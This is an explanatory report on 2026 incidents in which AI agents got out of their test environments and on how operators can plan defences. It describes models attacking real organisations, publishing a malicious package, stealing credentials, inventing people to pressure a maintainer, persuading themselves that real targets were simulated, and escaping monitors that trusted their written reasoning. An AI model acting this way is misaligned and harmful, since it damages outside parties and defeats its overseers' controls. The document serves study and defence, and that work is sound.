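Some security specialists blame the breach more on ordinary mistakes than on advanced AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that OpenAI had separated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared component with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually escape, so they limit the damage in advance. This criticism is largely justified, since the agents needed no special skill to leave notes on the server. But they also found several flaws that JFrog did not know about, and only a very capable conventional intruder could have done that in a few weeks.

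In *What Happened*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI rebuilt the server and fixed one flaw but kept training models that had already trained with the message board. OpenAI confirms that the agents that rebuilt the board in July came from a model trained while the original board existed. The leaders who handled the outage could hardly have acted on this, because they did not yet understand what the board was. The failure therefore lies with the staff who saw the board in May and June and did not pass the information on.

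In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls relying only on secure test environments a "losing battle" because more capable agents with the same motives will keep searching for holes.

Other critics say that OpenAI has left too much unexplained. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the technical report omits the exact instructions the agents received. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap, reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so the agents knew they were breaking the rules of the test. WIRED asks why OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until a day after the server failed, and finds it hard to tell from the report how much of the incident was due to the models' abilities and how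 much to OpenAI's setup.

The account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. The technical report says some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", while the company's accompanying post says they "should have". More details may become public, since 15 state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

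## Anthropic's test environments that were online by mistake

In four incidents at Anthropic, models had internet access from the start, although Anthropic had told them they had none. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to find their own way onto the internet. Anthropic's models therefore had better evidence about their access than the people running the tests, but all of them drew the wrong conclusion from it, at least for a while.

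### A false statement in the prompt

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag challenges, some of which come from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Each challenge gives the model a fictional scenario and a machine to attack. In each of the four incidents, Anthropic's prompt stated that the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open without either knowing.

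OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online, and by the next day they had found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

The search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of records. Anthropic found these records in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider later search of about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence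 that the method works, and it found nothing else as serious.

Staff could have found the fault before the first run by trying to reach an outside website from every machine in the exercise. The check would have had to include the target machines, because one model got online through them. Anthropic lists such a check among the precautions it and Irregular could have taken, along with watching the tests as they ran.

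### The four incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 had repeatedly failed to find the flag on its assigned target when it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. In four runs, it broke into the real company's systems and took login details and user data. In at least one, it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, was told to attack a fictional company whose setup instructions named a software package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI removed it within the hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into that company's database.

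The third model was one that Anthropic used for internal research. Its test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model then looked for the flag elsewhere and broke into another company's system, but stopped when it recognised the company's name.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a configuration mistake stopped the command from working, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

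Three of these four models looked elsewhere after the intended route failed or disappeared, as did many of the agents on OpenAI's ExploitGym. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package was the intended solution to Mythos 5's challenge.

### How the models treated signs that the targets were real

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Early on, Mythos 5 nearly realised that it was online. It reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the websites' identity, and it took the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. Its training data probably ended too early for a date in 2026 to look normal.

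The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. The model changed its mind much later, and only because of the company's name.

The internal model, the newest of the three, was the only one that stopped. Anthropic called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later replayed the internal model's run from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

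If the model had the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped (0.945^12 ≈ 0.51). It could do a lot of damage in that time. If each decision to continue makes the next one more likely, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which description is closer to the truth.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

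In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This view has some merit. Hacking tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the target is real. A capture-the-flag challenge is also an instruction to attack something, and Anthropic had given the models false information.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) added two problems with the models themselves. The models engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic also concedes there that its claims about what the models believed were too strong, given that it was relying only on what they had written.

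Anthropic was still investigating itself, but the second explanation is easier to trust than the first because it reflects worse on the company's models. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

The new explanation rests mainly on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence in isolation, but rarely did so after working for hours on the assumption that the system was not real.

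Staff also stopped at many points in the record and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged this.

In another experiment, staff edited the evidence and let the model continue. When they strengthened the signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. When staff inserted a line saying that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

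The other two models that Anthropic studied closely responded to different things:

| Model | What staff added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real site in about 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly always only reading |
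| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target gone |

More proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which had already recognized that it was. Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack, and it questioned this assumption without prompting in only 1.5% of replays. The internal model's result suggests that a working way to give up might have prevented its attack. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times.

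These experiments have weaknesses. The replays began partway through a run, so the model may simply have continued behaviour already in the record, and other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs of doubt they had not written down. It found some in Mythos 5, but considers that evidence weak.

### Better evidence and the wrong conclusion

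Anthropic's staff relied on a configuration they had not checked, while the models received replies from real servers for hours. This evidence helped the models less than one might expect, because the prompt also affected how they interpreted it. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that if there was no internet access, anything that looked like the internet must be an imitation, and a more convincing internet must be a more elaborate one.

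A simple calculation shows how much depends on this step. Suppose the prompt leaves an agent thinking there is a 1% chance that the network is real, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. After ten independent signs, the odds are

(1 / 99) × 2^10 ≈ 10.3,

or a probability of about 91%. Ten modest signs are enough to outweigh a very confident false statement. But if the agent decides each time that a good simulation would look just the same, it multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 2, and the probability is still 1% after a thousand signs. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published the package.

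An agent also doesn't have to be sure a target is real before stopping. When staff asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, it once answered 5%. If that figure were right, an agent that went ahead in twenty such situations would attack a real organisation once on average. When staff asked why it was continuing at 5%, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%.

An operator therefore can't count on an agent to correct a false description, even if the agent has everything it needs to do so. In most earlier cases where agents knew more than their operators, the agents understood their access correctly and used it, but here the models used their access while misunderstanding it.

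### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The problem can occur without a false statement about internet access. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and some of them attacked outsiders too.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on one of two simulated networks, a new one and an existing one that AISI wanted to compare. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

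| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody was monitoring the test itself, and staff learned of the behaviour on 28 July, when a general security alert flagged traffic leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

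If the runs were independent, a difference as large as the one between Mythos 5 (21% of runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The overall figure of 8% is also a poor guide to other settings. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

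*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test for AISI in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but weaker results. So Anthropic's false prompt may have made the wrong conclusion easier to reach, but Mythos 5 could reach it without a false prompt.

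### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic built a simulated challenge that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 (31%) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (33%), and lower still for two older ones, Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). On this test, Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than part of a steady improvement.

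Models can recognise that the test is a simulation, and this flaw is hard to remove. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they realise they are being tested. Newer models from other companies do not necessarily behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

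Anthropic did not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training. Models may learn to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it, partly because it suspected that the impossible tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more such training scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released model about 4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

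### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused its tests of hacking ability and resumed them with new safeguards. An automatic monitor now blocks a model that aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets online, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to:

- cut off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
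- have the model itself try to break out first, under close supervision;
- confirm that the challenge has a solution;
- state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

The first rule addresses the cause of Anthropic's incidents, but it would not help with a test that needs the internet, as AISI's did. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its tests around 1 October.

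Monitoring can also miss such incidents. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of the first three incidents to see which would have caught them. The new blocking monitors reliably caught them. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary hacking exercise.

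A monitor that reads records after a run flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated. When staff removed the model's reasoning, leaving only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. To catch both kinds of run, an operator would have to check each record twice, with and without the reasoning.

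## How an operator can plan for an agent that knows more

OpenAI and Anthropic both employ security specialists, yet both misjudged what their own agents could reach. Most companies know less about their systems, so they need a plan that still works when they are wrong about the machine. Security specialists call such a plan a threat model. It states in writing what the operator wants to protect, from whom, what that party can do, and which defences are in place against it.

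### Rules that work without a complete map

One useful rule comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of everything except the key. An operator who follows this rule assumes that the agent has read every manual, script and schedule, and does not rely on a defence that fails once the agent notices something, such as an oddly named file or an unlisted server.

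An agent can be harder to plan for than Kerckhoffs's enemy, because it may know of a route that the system's own designer has never heard of. Nobody can write a specific rule against such a route. Three of the design rules in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) help anyway:

- Least privilege: each program gets only the access its job requires, so an unknown route leads to less.
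- Refusal by default: the system denies whatever nobody has expressly allowed, so the operator doesn't have to think of a route in order to block it.
- Checking every access: the system checks each request as it arrives and does not rely on an earlier answer.

The third rule is easy to break by accident. *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker can then exploit an outdated approval.

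A less famous rule from 1975 fits the incidents of 2026 even better. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to share as few mechanisms as possible between users, because anything shared can carry information from one user to another, as OpenAI's package server did.

The operator has to apply these rules to other programs as well as to the agent. Rules that covered only the agent would still let it write to folder D, and the nightly job would still use administrator rights to run whatever the agent wrote there.

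### A plan for an agent that fixes bugs

A company that sells accounting software might use an agent that reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and proposes a change, which a developer reviews. A build server then compiles the new version, signs it with the company's key and sends it to customers. At first, the agent runs on a developer's machine under that developer's account.

The company starts by listing what it must not lose, since it certainly knows this better than the agent does. The list is the customers' data, the signing key, the main version of the code, and the records of what the agent did. The company also marks which losses it could undo. It can reverse a bad edit in minutes, but it cannot recall published customer data. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists typical threats to software that runs agents, including two that are easy to forget: information can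 leak from one task into a later one, and a failure can occur that nobody can trace to a particular action.

The next step is to list everything the agent can write and find out who or what reads it later.

| What the agent can write | What reads it later | What can happen then |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The build server, then customers' computers | The server signs the code and customers run it |
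| Tests | The test server | The server runs them with access to the test database |
| Build settings | The build server | The server starts whatever program they name, with the signing key within reach |
| The list of required packages | The installer on every developer's machine | The installer downloads and runs outside code |
| Comments on the bug report | Developers and other agents | They act on what the comments say |
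| The agent's own transcript | The agent's software, when it resumes a session | The software accepts a forged entry as the user's words |

Li and colleagues demonstrated the danger in the last row. All three coding agents they tested loaded a forged transcript entry as a message from the user.

A developer reviews source code before it reaches the build server, but the test server usually runs new tests before anyone has read them. The company should therefore assume that the agent can run any program on the test server. To complete the table, the company can ask its developers which programs read the project's files, and it can also record for a few weeks which programs open them. The developers will name the programs they know about, and the record will reveal most of the others, though it will miss a job that runs once a quarter.

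Then the company lists the agent's credentials and network connections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises operators to include keys, access grants and logged-in sessions when they assess the damage an agent could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. On the developer's machine, the agent might find a token that can change every project the company has, the password for the test database, and a browser session logged in to the company's cloud account. It can also reach the package server, the bug tracker and the internet. For each connection, the company has to work out what the system at the other end can do, including in response to a request that is only supposed to read data.

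Fixing a bug requires very little of this, so the company can remove the rest. It gives the agent a fresh virtual machine for each task, containing one project, a folder of approved packages and a token that expires after an hour. *Agentic AI and Security* draws on Willison's warning about agents that combine sensitive data, text from outsiders and a way to communicate with the outside world. The bug-fixing agent started with all three. It needs the company's code and the customers' bug reports, so the company has to cut outside communication. The agent can then no longer look up documentation online, so the company has to supply copies.

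The company could also forbid particular commands, but the agent probably knows other programs that do the same things. Limits on effects hold up better:

- The virtual machine can connect only to the site that stores the code, whichever program opens the connection.
- The agent's account can write to one folder, and a separate machine keeps a backup of it.
- The site that stores the code accepts changes from the agent's token only as proposals.
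- The build server takes its settings from a project that the agent cannot change.

The software that enforces these limits has to run outside the model. Li and colleagues judge defences by three criteria that Anderson proposed for any component that checks access: programs cannot bypass it, programs cannot tamper with it, and people can verify that it works. A rule in the agent's prompt meets none of these criteria. A second model that reviews actions is not a full solution either, because Li and colleagues found that such a reviewer received text the agent controlled.

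Finally, the company assumes that each barrier in turn has failed and checks what would limit the loss.

| Barrier that fails | What the agent gains | What still limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine | Control of the host | The host holds no customer data and no signing key |
| The network limit | A connection to the internet | The machine holds one project and a token that soon expires |
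| The developer's review | A harmful change in the main version | Staff use each new version for a week before customers get it |
| The monitor | Time to act unnoticed | Every run has a time limit, and the logs are on another machine |

The company has not prevented the loss in the second row, because the agent could still publish the project's code. The company may accept this risk or keep its most valuable code away from agents.

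The company also needs a reliable way to stop a run. In the products that Li and colleagues tested, a task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the program rather than the program itself, so the agent could report that a task had stopped while the program kept running. It is safer to switch off the whole virtual machine, cancel its credentials and cut its connection to the model.

### How rare an incident has to be

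Suppose that each run has a 1-in-100,000 chance of ending in a serious incident. That sounds safe, but a company whose developers start 2,000 runs a day will complete 100,000 runs in ten working weeks. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in that time is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

To keep the ten-week chance below 1%, the company would need a rate of about 1 in 10 million per run.

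The company could not confirm such a rate by testing. Even to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 test runs without an incident (0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05), and the tests would have to resemble real work closely. Limiting the harm from an incident, for example by keeping customer data off the machine, is usually more practical than proving that incidents are rare enough.

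The rate also combines how often an agent attempts something it shouldn't with how often the barriers fail to stop it. If one run in 1,000 includes an attempt, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, the rate is again 1 in 100,000.

### Barriers that fail together

Several barriers can bring the rate down quickly. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

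0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. But barriers often share a weakness. A container, a network filter and a monitor that all run on one host depend on the same kernel, so a single kernel flaw may defeat all of them. The table keeps each barrier's overall failure rate at one in ten and varies how often a shared cause defeats all three at once.

| Chance that a shared cause defeats all three | Chance that all three fail |
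|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared cause makes a complete failure about eleven times as likely. In that case, the company would gain more from moving the network filter to another machine than from adding a fourth barrier to the same host.

A single misunderstanding by the operator can also defeat several barriers at once, even if they use completely different software. If the operator wrongly believes that a package server can only supply packages, they will let the sandbox contact it, let its traffic through the network filter and tell the monitor to ignore that traffic.

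The assumption that barriers fail independently is even weaker when the agent is capable. Unlike an ordinary fault, an agent that gets past one barrier can spend hours studying the next, and may look for a weakness that would let it past both.

### Narrowing the gap in knowledge

Before an agent starts work, an operator can use a model's knowledge to check their own beliefs about the machine's permissions. The operator writes each important belief as a statement that a test could disprove, such as "nothing on this machine can send data to an outside server", and asks an agent to disprove it. The testing agent should be at least as capable as the one that will do the work, and preferably based on the same model, so that it can recall the same facts about the software.

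NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. It advises using AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. To follow that advice, the company has to build a copy of its system with invented data, and the copy may lack the mistake that makes the real system unsafe. If the agent finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the system is safe, since the agent might have found something with a larger budget. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the system.

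Accurate instructions take much less effort, provided they are written as prohibitions rather than claims about the environment. One such note was enough to stop Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored clear instructions, so an operator should use instructions to reduce attempts without relying on them to prevent every one.

The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it is stuck. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that uncertain agents stop by default and refer the problem to a person. The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited, because it comes mainly from Anthropic's replays with one internal model.

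The drawback is that agents will sometimes give up on work they could have done. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bugs are impossible to fix with the agent's access, and the agent correctly reports all 20. If it also wrongly reports 5% of the other 980, developers receive 49 unnecessary reports, and only 29% of the reports are justified. Reading 69 reports is still far less work than approving every command in 1,000 tasks. The company can measure the error rate by occasionally giving the agent a bug that a developer has already fixed.

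### Access granted one task at a time

Removing unnecessary access by hand works when every task needs the same access. Bug fixes need different access, so a token broad enough for all of them gives each one more than it needs. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a system that works out a separate set of permissions for every task.

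IntentCap calls such a set a lease. A lease names an operation, the thing it applies to, how often the agent may perform it and when the permission expires. The system builds the lease from four sources, and each source may fill in only certain parts:

- The user's request determines the goal, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions determine the procedure.
- Tool descriptions determine what a tool accepts and which credentials it uses.
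- Files, web pages and the results of earlier actions supply only data.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug in the invoicing project, and the bug report contains a hidden instruction to send the change to an attacker's project. The language model may follow the instruction and request a lease for that destination. A separate, conventional program checks the developer's request and refuses the lease because the destination isn't in it. It would also refuse if there were no attacker and the agent had misread a table heading as a project name. A lease can only narrow what the user authorised. If the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets less access than the agent has.

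Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four public sets of tests, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have refused. It also allowed all 3,813 harmless actions in a test of usefulness. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source to check that the separation mattered, IntentCap accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%).

These are good results for a prototype, but they come from recorded events. An attacker who knew about IntentCap would try to get text labelled as the user's request, and Zheng and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They also did not measure how often complete attacks succeed or how much delay the checks add. Even if the 3,746 events were a random sample of real attacks, a system that failed on 1 in 1,250 would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures.

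IntentCap can also be inconvenient. It does not let a document pasted into a request grant any authority, so a developer who pastes in a colleague's instructions may have to state the destination again.

Per-task access works well for an overeager agent, because a spare credential it finds on the machine has no lease. It helps less with the later readers listed in the table, because a bug fix requires a lease to edit source code, and the build server will run that code after the lease has expired.

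### What governments recommend

Official advice on agents changed noticeably during 2026, as the incidents became public.

| Guidance | Date | Main audience | Advice most relevant to the knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful Adoption*, from six agencies in five countries | 1 May | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Never give an agent broad access, and use agents only for low-risk tasks |
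| The NCSC's interim advice | 20 August | Organisations that build or run agents | Do not rely only on the safeguards built into a model, and deny network access by default where possible |
| *Key Practices*, from NIST, NSA and CISA | October | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the configuration frequently |

CISA (2026) announced the May guidance and named unexpected behaviour among the risks. According to the guidance, many failures arise from interactions between parts that work correctly on their own, so it recommends safety engineering methods that analyse the whole system. This is sensible advice for finding problems like the nightly job on folder D. But the guidance lists dozens of practices without ranking them, and its "hard constraints" include denylists, which can only cover what the operator knows about. Its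 advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would, if taken literally, rule out the bug-fixing agent, because that agent's code reaches every customer.

The NCSC's August advice puts the decisions in a more useful order. The NCSC recommends that an organisation first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, from making suggestions to acting entirely alone, and then choose controls to match (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). It acknowledges that agents may find weaknesses in the controls, and it plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

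Earlier NCSC guidance, from May, was stricter in one respect. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's advice that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. OpenAI's tests in July would not have met that standard.

The October document comes closest to the threat model described here. In it, NIST (the US standards institute), the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA call these systems "super intelligence". They define a control incident as an agent significantly overstepping its operator's limits without anyone instructing it to. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, so an organisation that counts only attacks by outsiders would miss control incidents entirely.

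NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near-miss as an event that did no such harm but carried a foreseeable risk of it. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May was at least a near-miss. An organisation that had already agreed on this definition and on whom to tell would have been more likely to act on it. However, the ten practices are voluntary and include many measures that only large companies can afford, such as independent outside auditors.

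Official sources disagree about how much to rely on people. According to *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, published by the British accountants' body ICAEW, AISI's incident report rates human vigilance above technical barriers for more capable agents. But the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code was examining one suspicious contribution, while developers who approve agents' actions all day accept nearly everything. An operator should save people's attention for a few decisions that cannot be undone.

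NIST (2026) is preparing more guidance. In November it published a draft classification of attacks on agents and asked for comments by 18 December. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports new CISA advice from December, but that advice concerns attackers who use AI, not an organisation's own agents.

### Stronger isolation or better-aligned models

The NCSC and the US agencies focus mostly on limits outside the model. The best argument for this is that a limit on access works whatever the agent's reasons are. If no network path leads to the customer database, the database is safe from planted instructions, overeagerness and simple mistakes, even after the company switches to a new model. An operator can also inspect a network path, but can't tell from inspecting a model what it will do in an untested situation. Finally, many of the holes that agents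 used in 2026 were ordinary mistakes that routine security work would have prevented.

People who put alignment first reply that isolation fails over time, because an agent needs only one hole that the operator missed, and agents' ability to find holes is improving faster than most organisations can repair them. Cotra calls containment a "losing battle" for this reason. Large training runs will also always include some broken tasks and badly configured servers, which can reward a model for looking for holes.

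Their other argument is harder to answer. An agent is useful only because of the access it has. The bug-fixing agent must write code that customers will run, and no sandbox can distinguish a good fix from one with a hidden flaw. A reviewer might be able to, but only by understanding the code about as well as the agent does. As agents write more of a company's software, more of the harm they could do requires only the access they need for their work.

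In the earlier calculation, isolation lowers the share of attempts that succeed (1 in 100), while alignment lowers the share of runs with an attempt (1 in 1,000). A tenfold improvement in either one reduces incidents by the same amount. But isolation is much less effective when alignment is poor, because a persistent agent that makes a thousand attempts in one run will probably get past a barrier that stops 99% of them.

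Alignment is also difficult to measure. *Careful Adoption* warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so a low rate of attempts in tests may not carry over to real work. Tests can still catch serious problems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision shows that a developer can hold back a model for poor alignment, but also that a new model can turn out less aligned even when its developer is trying hard to improve alignment.

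Most operators cannot retrain the models they use, but they can choose among models, give clear instructions and review the results. They can also start removing unnecessary access at once, so isolation should come first. Making the bug-fixing agent's code safe probably requires a better-aligned model, but protecting the customer database does not, because the agent never needed access to it.
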